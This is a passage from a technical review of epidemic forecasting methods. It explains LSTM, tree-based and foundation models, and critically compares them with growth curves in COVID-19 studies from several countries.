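An LSTM processes the window one day at a time. It carries two sets of numbers from each day to the next. The hidden state h serves as short-term memory, and the memory cell c serves as long-term memory. An LSTM with 50 units has 50 numbers in each set.

Three gates control what happens to these numbers. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies another number, so 0 blocks it and 1 lets all of it through. The network computes each gate from the new count xₜ and the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁ with the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the logistic curve again, with a ceiling of 1.

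The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep:

fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

The input gate sets how much new information to add, and a fourth equation calculates that information as a candidate value between −1 and 1:

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

gₜ = tanh(W_g xₜ + U_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

The new memory is the part of the old memory that remains plus the part of the candidate that enters:

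cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

The output gate then sets how much of the memory goes into the new hidden state:

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

The W, U and b terms are parameters that keep the same values on every day of the window. Suppose one unit has a memory of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.3 and a candidate value of 0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.87. With an output gate of 0.6, the new hidden value is 0.6 × tanh(0.87), or 0.42. If a sudden fall in cases lowered the forget gate to 0.1, the new memory would be only 0.23, and the earlier days would have little further influence on the forecast.

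After the last day of the window, an output layer multiplies each of the 50 hidden values by its own weight, sums the products and adds a constant. The result is the forecast for the next day.

The memory cell solves a problem with simpler recurrent networks, which have only a hidden state. Training works backwards from the forecast error through each day of the window to find how every weight should change. In a simple recurrent network, the error signal may shrink at every step. If it halves each time, about one ten-thousandth of it is left after 13 steps, so the first day of the window has almost no effect on training. In an LSTM, the signal can travel back along the memory cell, where the forget gate controls how fast it fades. With a gate value of 0.95, about half is left after 13 steps.

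The original LSTM of the 1990s had no forget gate, so it could not reset its memory. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM: A Search Space Odyssey*, compared the standard design with eight variants in 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music. No variant was significantly better, and the forget gate was one of the two most critical parts. They did not test epidemic data, but their result suggests that changing the gates is unlikely to improve forecasts of case counts much.

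### 10,400 parameters and 351 examples

An LSTM has four equations with adjustable parameters, one for each gate and one for the candidate value. With 50 units and one input, each equation has 50 weights for the new count, 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the previous hidden state and 50 constants. That makes 2,600 per equation and 10,400 in total. The general formula, which Lu (2016), in *Empirical Evaluation of A New Approach to Simplifying Long Short-term Memory (LSTM)*, gives for m inputs and n units, is

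N = 4(mn + n² + n)

The output layer adds another 51 parameters. A logistic curve has three parameters, so fitting it to 30 days of counts gives ten observations per parameter. The LSTM has about 30 parameters per training example.

With so many parameters, a model can overfit, reproducing the noise in its training data as well as the pattern. Suppose a laboratory reports a backlog of 3,000 cases on one Thursday. An LSTM can reproduce the spike, which a logistic curve is too rigid to follow, and may then forecast another whenever the previous 14 days look similar. AICc, the criterion that penalises growth curves for extra parameters, does not work here because its last term divides by n − k − 1, which is negative when the model has more parameters than examples.

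Forecasters therefore set aside the last part of the training period as a validation set and measure the model's error on it during training. The training error usually keeps falling, while the validation error falls at first and then rises as the network starts to fit noise. Early stopping ends training when the validation error has stopped improving. Greff and colleagues stopped after 15 passes through the data without improvement. This check is less reliable in an epidemic, because the last two weeks of data may all come from the same phase of a wave, and the settings that work best during a decline may work poorly during the next rise.

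Another restraint is a penalty on large weights:

L = E + ψ Σ wᵢ²

Here E is the forecast error, the wᵢ are the weights and ψ sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimises L instead of E, so a weight grows only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. If ψ is too large, the network cannot follow the real pattern. *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* combined this penalty with random noise added to the inputs. It also trained every network from ten random starting points and took the median of the ten forecasts, because the same network can end up with quite different weights depending on where training starts.

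Another option is dropout, which sets a random share of the units to zero at each training step so that the network cannot rely heavily on any one of them. In *Optimisation of non-pharmaceutical measures in COVID-19 growth via neural networks*, Riccardi, Gemignani and colleagues (2020) used a dropout rate of 69% in their model for Taiwan, an LSTM with 770 units that read each window both forwards and backwards. By Lu's formula, the model had more than two million parameters in each direction, and it was trained on about two and a half months of data. The lowest reported errors came from the best of 1,000 runs, tested on the last five days of the series. With that many attempts at five points, some runs will do well by luck, so those errors are weak evidence that dropout had controlled the overfitting.

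Restraints like these make a network less flexible than its parameter count suggests, because they keep many weights close to zero. But they cannot add examples of situations missing from the training data.

### Forecasting several days ahead

A model that outputs the next day's count can forecast two weeks ahead if the forecaster feeds each prediction back as an input. This is recursive forecasting. With a 14-day window and a forecast origin at day t, the first two steps are

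ŷₜ₊₁ = f(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋₁₃)

ŷₜ₊₂ = f(ŷₜ₊₁, yₜ, …, yₜ₋₁₂)

From the 15th day of the forecast, all the inputs are themselves forecasts. Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues explain in *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (2011) that errors in the early steps carry forward into the later ones, especially once the horizon is longer than the window. If cases grow by 10% a day and the model predicts 12%, its forecast is 2% too high after one day, 13% after a week, 29% after two weeks and 72% after 30 days.

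Direct forecasting uses a separate model for each horizon h:

ŷₜ₊ₕ = fₕ(yₜ, yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋₁₃)

In direct forecasting, every input is a real count, so no forecast error feeds into the next forecast. But a 14-day forecast needs 14 models, and because each is trained separately, their forecasts may not form a smooth curve. A multi-output model avoids both problems by producing all 14 values with one network, though every horizon must share the same structure. Ben Taieb and colleagues compared these strategies on 111 series of daily cash machine withdrawals, forecasting 56 days ahead, and the multi-output strategies did best.

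The trade-off is clearer in influenza data. In *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026) compared a recursive LSTM with one that output all four weeks of the forecast at once, using about 20 years of weekly data on the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness in ten US regions. The recursive version had a lower mean squared error for the first week (0.121 against 0.145) but a higher one for the fourth (0.829 against 0.735). The multi-output LSTM's error also grew about fivefold over the four weeks, so most of the growth comes from the difficulty of forecasting further ahead, and feeding back predictions adds somewhat to it.

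Many models combine the two approaches by forecasting in blocks. In the benchmark by Panja and colleagues, the models learned to forecast the next 12 values from the previous 24. A 30-day forecast takes three rounds, and all 24 inputs to the third round are forecasts.

### Random forests and gradient boosting

A decision tree makes a forecast by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs, such as whether yesterday's count was above 800 and then whether the count a week ago was below 500. Each path through the tests ends in a group of training examples, called a leaf, and the forecast is the average outcome in that leaf. Unlike an LSTM, a tree has no built-in way to represent time order. *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees* (2024) notes that forecasters have to supply this information through inputs such as the counts 1, 7 and 14 days earlier or the average over the past week.

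A single deep decision tree overfits easily. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of trees, each trained on a different random sample of the examples and with a random choice of inputs. The trees' errors differ, so they partly cancel. With case counts, drawing the examples in blocks of consecutive days preserves the dependence between neighbouring days.

Gradient boosting builds trees in sequence, training each one to predict the errors left by the earlier ones. A learning rate shrinks each correction. For example, the trees so far might forecast 400 cases for a day that had 500. If each new tree predicts the full remaining error and the learning rate is 0.1, the forecast moves to 410, then 419, and reaches about 488 after 20 trees. Small steps make it easier to stop before the trees begin to fit noise. According to *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025), boosting usually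 outperforms random forests but has more settings to tune. XGBoost, a popular version, also penalises complex trees.

### Counts above the training range

Trees forecast poorly when an epidemic is growing, because a leaf's forecast is an average of past outcomes and can never be higher than the largest count in the training data. Suppose the highest daily count so far is 1,000 cases and the top leaf contains days with 900, 950 and 1,000. The tree forecasts 950 for tomorrow, and if that forecast is used as the next input, it forecasts 950 for every day after that. *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees* (2026) shows the same thing with an artificial rising series, where a tree forecasts 18 for all eight future steps.

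A random forest averages trees, so, like a single tree, it cannot forecast above the highest value in its training data. Boosted trees add up corrections, and an unusual combination of inputs can push the total slightly above that value, but their forecasts also stop changing once the inputs go beyond the training range. *Improved Sales Forecasting using Trend and Seasonality Decomposition with LightGBM* (2023) warns against using either method directly on a series with a clear upward trend.

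The usual remedy is to change what the trees predict. If weekly cases have been 500, 600, 720 and 864, they are growing by 20% a week, and the next count would be about 1,037. Trees trained on the weekly changes of 100, 120 and 144 can forecast at most 864 + 144 = 1,008. Trees trained on the growth ratio, which was 1.2 each week, forecast 1,037, so ratios are the better choice for exponential growth. Trees trained on ratios still cannot forecast faster growth than any in their training data, which they might need to do for a more contagious variant. Another option is to forecast the trend with a separate statistical model and use the trees to predict the remainder.

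### Scaling for neural networks

Neural networks also have trouble with counts above those in their training data, because the functions σ and tanh are nearly flat for large inputs. Forecasters therefore rescale the counts first, often by dividing by the largest count in the training data. If that count is 5,000, a day with 5,000 cases becomes 1. In a later wave, 15,000 cases become 3 and 20,000 become 4. Since tanh(3) is 0.995 and tanh(4) is 0.999, a unit that applies tanh directly to its input gives nearly the same output for both. The network's output also has an upper limit, because it is a weighted sum of hidden values that cannot exceed 1.

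Yan and colleagues anticipated this problem in early 2020 and set the maximum by hand, above the counts in their data. This lets the network predict higher counts, but the forecaster has to guess how large the epidemic could become, which is much of what the forecast is supposed to determine.

A more general solution is to scale each window separately. The forecaster might take logarithms and subtract the last value in the window, so that the network learns growth relative to that value. A window ending at 15,000 cases a day then looks the same as one ending at 150 if both are growing by 5% a day. Reversible instance normalisation (2022) subtracts each window's own mean, divides by its own standard deviation, and undoes both steps on the forecast. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (2026) explains that the method is used because a mean and standard deviation from the training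 period no longer describe the data after the level has shifted.

*Forecasting Across Time Series Databases using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) finds that window scaling limits how steep a trend the network can forecast and makes forecasts rather conservative, although in simulations the method still followed fast exponential growth. A network that receives only scaled windows also has no information about how many people have already been infected, whereas a growth curve slows down as the running total approaches the final size. The forecaster can supply the total as an extra input, but the total needs scaling too.

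### Extra inputs

A learned model can use any series that might help predict case counts, such as the vaccination, mobility and weather data in some of the Spanish models. Riccardi and colleagues used 11 daily series for Italy and Taiwan, including border rules, testing, flights, temperature, humidity and Google searches. Laws and rules must first be converted to numbers, so the team scored border rules for foreign visitors from 0 (no restrictions) to 7 (a ban on entry).

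A 50-unit LSTM with one input has 10,400 parameters, and each extra input adds only 200. The shortage of varied examples is a bigger problem. A country that has locked down once provides one example of a lockdown, which probably coincided with more testing, less travel and warmer weather. The network can fit the fall in cases using any of these changes, and the fit gives little indication of which one will matter next time.

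A two-week forecast could use the weather or mobility of those two weeks only if those had been forecast too, so most models rely on past values. Jafari and colleagues lagged their extra inputs to match what would have been available when each forecast was made. In one of their tests, with only three years of influenza history, adding hospital admissions as an input reduced a neural network's error.

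### Pooled training

In pooled training, one model learns from many series, such as the case counts of every region in a country. Forecasters call this a global model, while a local model is fitted to one series. With 50 regions and a year of data, the 14-day windows give 17,550 examples instead of 351, so the examples outnumber the LSTM's parameters. All the regions share the same weights, but the LSTM keeps a separate hidden state and memory for each region. A forecast for one region uses only that region's recent counts unless the forecaster adds other regions' counts as inputs.

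The gain from pooling regions is smaller than the number of examples suggests because neighbouring regions often have their waves at about the same time. Pooling helps most when the waves come at different times. A model trained only on a country in its first rise has no example of a decline, but a pooled model can learn from a country whose wave peaked a month earlier, or from past epidemics of other diseases.

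Pooling requires scaling the case counts, or the largest regions would dominate the training. *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series* (2020) describes the usual approach of removing each series' own scale and restoring it after forecasting. It calls this a strong assumption, because the model then treats a small outbreak and a large one alike if their relative growth is the same. Small outbreaks are noisier, so the assumption is only partly true. Pooling also works best when the series are similar, and *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* cautions that one model for series from unrelated fields may not give the best results.

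*Flusion* (2024) describes a pooled model that came first in the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's influenza challenge for 2023/24. It forecasts hospital admissions in each state, and its gradient-boosted trees learned from three kinds of influenza data in many places at once. It also shows how trees can produce a range instead of a single number. In quantile regression, the trees learn a value q that the outcome should stay below with probability p. For an outcome y, the training error is

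p(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y is below q

When the quantile level p is 0.9, an outcome 100 cases above the forecast q adds 90 to the loss and one 100 cases below adds 10, so training raises q until only about a tenth of outcomes exceed it. Repeating this for several values of p gives the ends of the forecast ranges. Flusion averages these quantiles across two boosted-tree models and one simpler statistical model.

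### Time-series foundation models

Pretraining extends pooling to a huge collection of series, most of which may have nothing to do with disease. Developers train a large network, called a time-series foundation model, on these series. In zero-shot forecasting, a forecaster gives the model an epidemic's recent counts and receives a forecast without training it on that epidemic. The epidemic's short history is no longer an obstacle to fitting, because the model's parameters are already fixed.

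TimesFM and Chronos-2, which had the lowest median errors in Panja and colleagues' benchmark, both use attention instead of an LSTM's day-by-day memory. For each step of the forecast, attention calculates a weight for every part of the input and combines the parts using those weights. In a daily series with a weekly cycle, the model might give previous Mondays large weights when forecasting a Monday. A distant day can therefore influence the forecast directly, without its information passing through a long chain of forget gates.

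TimesFM divides the input into patches (short runs of consecutive values) and learns to predict what comes next from the patches so far. It was trained on both real and synthetic series. Chronos-2 was trained on a large collection of synthetic series and can take several related series at once, such as the counts for all regions of a country. Panja and colleagues note that the two models need little time for training but more for forecasting, partly because they feed their own output back in. Errors can therefore accumulate, as in a recursive LSTM.

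A forecaster can also continue training a pretrained model on the target disease, which is called fine-tuning. Jafari and colleagues pretrained a transformer called PatchTST on several collections of data, then fine-tuned it on influenza-like illness. The collections included influenza hospital admissions, COVID-19 deaths, road traffic and 100,000 mixed series from a forecasting competition. Pretraining on each collection lowered the average error, with larger gains three and four weeks ahead. Road traffic data helped too, which suggests that the network learned some general patterns of trends and cycles. Hospital admissions helped slightly more on average, probably because they rise and fall with the same infections.

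## Curves and learned models compared on single countries' counts

Most direct comparisons of growth curves with learned models use one country's COVID-19 counts. The learned model is often more accurate, with errors of one or two percent. Several of these results come from tests that would favor any flexible model, and in some cases the learned model's lead disappears once the comparison includes a persistence baseline. In the most careful study, which used Spanish data from late 2021, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate, and averaging their forecasts improved accuracy.

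In *Deep learning for Covid-19 forecasting*, Kamalov, Rajab and colleagues (2022) found 152 papers and preprints from April 2020 to February 2022 and kept 53 after a quality screening. Most used an LSTM or a variant of one. The papers usually compared their models with other neural networks or with ARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts from past values and past errors, and rarely with growth curves.

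A typical model in these papers used five days of counts to forecast the next day's. Kamalov and colleagues doubt that an LSTM's long memory helps much with so short an input. Some studies used as little as two weeks of training data, and most used data from before 2021. Many forecast the running total, for which repeating yesterday's figure usually gives an error below 0.5%. Kamalov and colleagues conclude that neural networks outperformed traditional models, but they base this largely on the kinds of test they criticise.

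### A network made of logistic curves

Conde-Gutiérrez, Colorado and Hernández-Bautista (2021), in *Comparison of an artificial neural network and Gompertz model*, forecast the running total of COVID-19 deaths in Mexico. They chose the total because daily deaths fluctuated too much to show a trend. They fitted both models to data up to 31 October 2020 and compared the forecasts with the deaths reported from 1 to 15 November. The largest error on any day was 2.22% for the network and 5.48% for the Gompertz curve.

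The network's only input is the number of days since the first death. It has three hidden units and ten coefficients:

D(t) = a₀ + a₁ tanh(w₁t + b₁) + a₂ tanh(w₂t + b₂) + a₃ tanh(w₃t + b₃)

Since tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, where σ is the logistic function, each of the three terms is a logistic curve in time, stretched and shifted. The network takes no past counts as input and is not trained on other epidemics. It is closer to the sub-epidemic models, which add several growth curves together, than to an LSTM. The comparison was in effect between one growth curve with three parameters and a sum of three growth curves with ten.

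Conde-Gutiérrez and colleagues made forecasts by choosing a death total and finding the day on which the network's curve reaches it. They searched for that day with a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidate answers by repeated selection and mutation. This "inverse" network uses the same curve to find the day from the total, so it contains no extra information.

Fifteen days is a short period for testing forecasts of a cumulative total. Mexico's total rose by 14,107 deaths in October, about 455 a day. At that pace, 15 more days would add about 6,800 deaths, so a forecast of no further deaths would be only about 7% too low. The Gompertz curve's error of 5.48% is not much smaller. The network's error of 2.22% is about 2,200 deaths, a third of the number those 15 days would add.

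Both models also forecast the total for the end of the year. Mexico's health ministry had reported 125,807 deaths by 31 December.

| Forecast from the end of October | Deaths by 31 December | New deaths in November and December | Error on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gompertz curve | 100,482 | 8,729 | −20% |
| Neural network | 109,724 | 17,971 | −13% |
| October's daily average continued | about 119,500 | about 27,800 | −5% |
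| Reported | 125,807 | 34,054 | |

The network came closer than the Gompertz curve but still missed almost half of the deaths in those two months. Extending October's average would have been more accurate than either. A Gompertz curve has to level off, and so does the network's sum of tanh terms once every term has flattened, so neither model could forecast a winter wave that the data up to October did not yet show.

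*Predictive models for COVID-19 cases, deaths and recoveries in Algeria* (2021) compares the same kind of inverse network with the logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy curves on data from 25 February 2020 to 10 January 2021. The logistic curve was best for cases, with an error of 0.92%, the Gompertz curve for deaths (1.14%), and the network for recoveries (1.16%). Because a different model was best for each series, chance probably explains much of the ranking. The errors are also hard to interpret, because 0.92% on a running total would be good for a forecast a month ahead but poor for one a day ahead.

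### Seven days in April 2020

Yan and colleagues compared their LSTM with a logistic curve and the Hill equation, an S-shaped curve from biochemistry. They forecast the running total of cases for 10 to 16 April 2020 in Tianjin, Hong Kong, South Korea and Italy. The epidemic was nearly over in the first three, and Tianjin's total rose by only three cases between the first and last day. They used data from the Chinese provinces of Hubei, Henan and Zhejiang only to compare two versions of the LSTM.

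The table gives the average percentage errors. The last column is a persistence baseline for 11 to 16 April, calculated from the true totals in the paper.

| Place | LSTM | Logistic | Hill | Repeating the previous day's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | 1.7% | 14.7% | 7.6% | 0.3% |
| Hong Kong | 3.2% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 5.1% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| Italy | 0.8% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.2% |

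For Hong Kong, the paper's summary gives the LSTM's error as 0.86%, but the daily forecasts in the paper are 3.2% too high on average. With the corrected figure, the Hill curve is more accurate than the LSTM there. Persistence is more accurate than the LSTM everywhere except Italy, where cases were still rising by thousands a day. Even in Italy, adding the previous day's new cases to the previous day's total would have given an error of 0.39% for 12 to 16 April, against 0.57% for the LSTM.

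The comparison with the previous day's total is fair because the LSTM seems to have received that total too. Each of its forecasts for South Korea from 11 April on is about 1.0186 times the true total of the day before, and for Italy the ratio is always about 1.015. This pattern suggests that the LSTM made seven separate one-day forecasts, each starting from the true count, whereas the curves forecast the whole week from a single starting date.

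If the LSTM had used its own South Korean forecasts as inputs and kept multiplying by 1.0186, it would have reached about 11,900 cases by 16 April, 12% above the true 10,613. The logistic curve was 7% too low on that day.

The curves had their own handicap, since least squares fits the whole history and can leave the end of a curve far from the last known count. South Korea's logistic curve ended well below that count. It gave 9,770 cases for 10 April, about 700 too few, when the total was growing by only about 30 a day. A running total cannot fall, so a forecaster could have removed most of this error by shifting the curve up to start from the last count.

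### A logistic curve and an LSTM for Mexico

In *Data Analysis and Forecasting of the COVID-19 Spread*, Gomez-Cravioto, Diaz-Ramos and colleagues (2021) fitted three formulas to 84 days of Mexico's cumulative case count, up to 21 May 2020: a straight line on a logarithmic scale, a polynomial and a logistic curve. The paper calls the logistic curve "generalized", but it is the ordinary three-parameter form. The logistic curve had a root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of the average squared error) of 536 cases, compared with 2,299 for the line and 3,782 for the polynomial.

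The logistic curve put the inflection point at 18 May, three days before the data ended. It implied a final size of 99,592 cases, and 11,036 deaths by late August. By 30 September, Mexico had reported 77,646 deaths, seven times the forecast. Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues had made the forecast conditional on people continuing to comply with the lockdown. Although the curve fit the past data best, an error that large makes it little use for planning.

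They then forecast daily cases with an LSTM and with vector autoregression (VAR), a statistical model in which each series depends on recent values of all the series. Both models used weather and mobility data as well as cases. On the last 20% of the data, the RMSE was 275 cases a day for the LSTM and 630 for the VAR.

The VAR was a weak baseline. With nine variables and seven days of history, each of its equations has 64 coefficients, about as many as there were training days. The LSTM had two layers of 200 and 100 units, or more than 280,000 parameters, and even fewer training examples. When the team tested the LSTM again on data from 14 October to 3 November 2020, its RMSE rose to 1,411, probably in part because case counts were higher.

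This paper never compares the LSTM with the logistic curve. The curve's 536 is an error on the running total and the LSTM's 275 an error on daily cases. Yet the summary in Kamalov and colleagues lists the paper as one in which an LSTM had lower errors than growth models. It also gives the LSTM's percentage error as 0.47. That figure seems to come from a statement in the paper that the LSTM's RMSE was 47% lower than the VAR's, which is a different quantity. (The two RMSEs actually differ by 56%.)

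### Spain, October to December 2021

Heredia Cacha and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on daily cases, with a true 14-day horizon. They refitted four growth curves (logistic, Gompertz, Richards and Bertalanffy) for each forecast.

The learned models were a random forest, gradient boosting, k-nearest neighbours and kernel ridge regression. K-nearest neighbours finds the past windows most similar to the current one and averages what came after them. Kernel ridge regression also forecasts from similarity to past windows, with a penalty on large weights. The team left neural networks for future work. The training data ran from January to 1 September 2021, the validation data covered the following month, and the test data ran from 2 October to 31 December.

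The learned models forecast recursively, using their own predictions in place of true counts after the forecast origin. Forecasting all 14 days at once gave substantially worse results, the opposite of what happened with the cash machine withdrawals described earlier. Eight months of data from one country may be too little to train a model with 14 outputs.

Spain published mobility figures only for Wednesdays and Sundays, so the team gave each Monday and Tuesday the previous Wednesday's value, which a forecaster would already have had. They also lagged the vaccination, mobility and weather data by 14 days, so a two-week forecast needed no future values of these inputs.

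Within each group, the team averaged the models' forecasts, giving more weight to models with a lower RMSE in the validation month. The table shows the errors on the test period.

| Forecast | MAPE, cases only | MAPE, all inputs | RMSE, cases only | RMSE, all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four learned models | 58% | 42% | 9,507 | 9,624 |
| Four growth curves | 50% | – | 9,713 | – |
| All eight | 31% | 34% | 9,201 | 9,471 |

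When the learned models use only case counts, they have a lower RMSE than the growth curves but a higher MAPE. When they use all inputs, they have lower error on both measures, though the difference in RMSE is less than 1%. Combining all eight models gives the lowest error in every column.

#### Opposite biases

The combination works because the two kinds of model err in opposite directions. In the validation month, when case numbers were stable, the learned models forecast too many cases and the curves too few. For example, if the true count is 1,000, the learned models forecast 1,400 and the curves forecast 700, their errors are 40% and 30%, but the average of the two forecasts is 1,050, an error of 5%.

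The curves' forecasts are low because a curve fitted to a running total has to level off eventually. The learned models' forecasts may be high because their training data included two large waves. A model that averages past outcomes will tend to raise its forecast for a quiet autumn towards the level of those waves.

Combining the models helps because their errors are opposite, so improving one group can make the combination worse. Adding vaccination, mobility and weather data cut the learned models' MAPE from 58% to 42% but raised the MAPE of the eight-model combination from 31% to 34%. The improved learned models no longer overestimated cases enough to offset the curves' underestimates. Such a combination is fragile because it relies on both biases keeping their size and direction.

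Both kinds of model became less accurate the further ahead they forecast. In the validation month they were about equally accurate at the shortest horizons, but the learned models then deteriorated faster, likely because errors build up in recursive forecasting. The team tried separate weights for each day of the horizon, which should have given the curves more weight in the second week, but the results were no better overall. They attributed this to the small validation set, which also seems to be why a second-level random forest they trained to combine the forecasts failed.

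#### What Omicron did to the errors

The Omicron variant began to spread in Spain in mid-November, halfway through the test, and cases grew exponentially. The growth curves' forecasts were then far too low. The learned models' forecasts were too high at short horizons and too low at longer ones.

Before Omicron, the best learned models used all the inputs, but afterwards the best ones used only cases. Heredia Cacha and colleagues explain that the new variant produced more cases at the same levels of mobility and vaccination, so the relationships learned from earlier months no longer held.

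The training data may also have caused another problem. Neither k-nearest neighbours nor a random forest can forecast more cases than the highest count in its training data, which ended on 1 September. The curves, by contrast, were refitted to the latest 30 days at each forecast origin. That difference favours the curves, and a learned model retrained every week might have done better in December.

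Omicron also explains why the two error measures disagree. RMSE gives most weight to the largest misses, which came during Omicron, when every model was far off. By RMSE, the combination beats the learned models by only 3% and the curves by 5%. MAPE gives a quiet day in October the same weight as a day in late December, and by MAPE the combination's error is 47% lower than the learned models' and 38% lower than the curves'. MAPE also favours low forecasts, which may make the curves look better than they are. Anyone planning hospital beds for December would have cared more about RMSE, and would have gained little from the combination.

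#### What the learned models relied on

To measure each input's influence, the team calculated SHAP values, which divide a forecast into contributions from its inputs. The most recent case counts had by far the largest influence. Higher counts in the latest week raised the forecast, while higher counts 8 to 13 days earlier lowered it.

Heredia Cacha and colleagues found the negative effect counterintuitive and had no clear explanation. The models may have been extrapolating a trend. If cases were 1,000 a day last week and 800 the week before, a rule that adds the difference to last week's count forecasts 1,000 + (1,000 − 800) = 1,200. This rule gives last week's count a positive weight and the earlier count a negative one.

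A model that relies so heavily on the latest counts may forecast much like a persistence baseline, which repeats last week's counts. The main results do not include this baseline, so it is unclear whether a MAPE of 31% beats it. In quiet weeks, it would be hard to beat.

### Test designs that favour the flexible model

Some of the faults in these studies help any model with many parameters, whatever its real skill. The table shows where each one occurs.

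| Fault | Studies |
|---|---|
| Error measured on the fitted data | Yan and colleagues, for the Chinese provinces |
| One-step forecasts from true counts against curves with a single origin | Yan and colleagues, judging by the printed forecasts |
| Scaling or smoothing before the split | Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues |
| Shuffled split | Conde-Gutiérrez and colleagues; Heredia Cacha and colleagues, for tuning only |
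| Choices made with the help of test data | Heredia Cacha and colleagues; possibly Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues |
| A single test period | Conde-Gutiérrez and colleagues; Yan and colleagues; Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues |
| No persistence baseline in the main results | All four |

Judging models by in-sample error is the easiest fault to spot. *Logistic Sigmoidal and Neural Network Modeling for COVID-19 Death Waves* reports correlations above 0.9999 for logistic-type curves fitted to deaths in Italy, Brazil, Switzerland and Peru, and RMSEs between 0.013 and 0.025 for its neural networks. Correlations and RMSEs cannot be compared with each other, and these in-sample values do not show how well the models forecast. The Algerian study also concluded that a good fit did not go with good forecasts, although all four of its models fitted with an R² above 0.97.

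Conde-Gutiérrez and colleagues assigned 60% of the days at random to training, 20% to testing and 20% to validation, so most test days had training days close by on both sides. Any flexible curve can fill such gaps without being able to forecast, so this was not an out-of-sample test. Suppose cumulative deaths were 50,000 on Monday and 50,900 on Wednesday, and the model has to estimate Tuesday's total. If 400 people died on Tuesday and 500 on Wednesday, the true total is 50,400, and the midpoint of 50,450 is off by only 0.1%. The comparison for November was a real out-of-sample test, so the shuffling affected only the choice of network and the apparent quality of its fit.

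Heredia Cacha and colleagues chose the settings of their learned models by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and checks a model on each part after training it on the other four. The model therefore often learns from days that come after the ones it is checked on, so the chosen settings may allow too much flexibility for real forecasting. The final test errors are still out-of-sample.

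Scaling the whole series before splitting it leaks information about the test period into training. Suppose daily cases peak at 2,000 in the training period and 3,000 in the test period. If the analyst divides by 3,000, the training data peak at 0.67 and the test data at 1, within the range where a neural network responds well. A forecaster at the time would have divided by 2,000, and the test data would have reached 1.5, where tanh flattens out. The mistake therefore makes growing epidemics easier for neural networks to forecast, but it does not help a growth curve fitted to unscaled counts.

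Gomez-Cravioto and colleagues describe taking logarithms, smoothing and rescaling the data before they describe splitting off the test data. Their smoothing gave each new day a weight of 0.2 and the previous smoothed value a weight of 0.8. If they smoothed the test counts in the same way, the LSTM had a much easier target than real daily counts.

Test data can also leak in through the choice of models. Heredia Cacha and colleagues started with more than four learned models and dropped some after seeing results on both the validation set and the test set. They also tried seven combinations of inputs and reported those that worked best. Some of the selected models and inputs will have done best by luck on those particular months. The growth curves involved far fewer choices, so they benefited less from this selection, which probably makes the learned models look a little better than they would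 on new data.

A persistence baseline would have exposed several of these problems, and simple statistical models can serve a similar purpose. *On the Implementation of the Artificial Neural Network Approach* compared a neural network with five such models on Pakistan's data from 10 March to 3 July 2020. The network was better for deaths and recoveries. For confirmed cases, a moving-average model, which corrects its forecasts using its own recent errors, was best, and a closely related model came second.

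## Accuracy of the curves from five days to a month ahead

Growth curves often forecast cumulative cases to within a few percent five days ahead. Two weeks to a month ahead, their errors can reach tens of percent, and the forecasts are usually too low while an epidemic is still growing. The five-day errors are small largely because health authorities have already reported most of the cases in the total by the time of the forecast.

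### South Africa, June and July 2020

In *Short-term real-time prediction of total number of reported COVID-19 cases*, Reddy, Shkedy and colleagues (2021) fitted growth curves to South Africa's cumulative cases up to 22 June 2020, when the total was 101,590, and compared the forecasts with the next month's counts. They tried the Richards and Gompertz curves, two versions of the logistic, and the Weibull curve, which replaces the Gompertz curve's exponential in time with a power of time. For national cases, the fitting converged only for the Richards curve and the two logistics. The logistics gave nearly identical forecasts, so the table shows only the three-parameter one. "New cases" are all those reported after 22 June.

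| Date | Days after last data | Reported total | Logistic, error on total | Logistic, error on new cases | Richards, error on total | Richards, error on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 4 | 124,590 | +3% | +16% | +0.4% | +2% |
| 1 July | 9 | 159,333 | −0.3% | −1% | −6% | −18% |
| 6 July | 14 | 205,721 | −6% | −12% | −17% | −34% |
| 11 July | 19 | 264,184 | −13% | −21% | −29% | −47% |
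| 17 July | 25 | 324,221 | −17% | −24% | −38% | −55% |
| 22 July | 30 | 381,798 | −19% | −26% | −45% | −62% |

From 6 July, both curves were too low, and the gap kept widening. For 17 to 22 July, the Richards curve implied about 1,700 new cases a day, while South Africa was reporting about 11,500. Reddy and colleagues conclude that such forecasts are reliable for at most 10 days.

The curves did worse in provinces whose epidemics had taken off later. Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, had 22,341 cases on 22 June. A logistic curve with a change of growth rate at the start of June levelled off at about 36,500, but by 22 July Gauteng had reported 144,582. The data showed no sign of a peak yet, so small bends in the latest counts probably determined the position of the curve's inflection point.

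The ranges around the forecasts were far too narrow. For each of the three national curves, the 95% range contained the outcome on only one of the six dates. Reddy and colleagues suggest joining the ranges, from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. The joined range contains the outcomes for 26 June and 1 July but none of the later ones.

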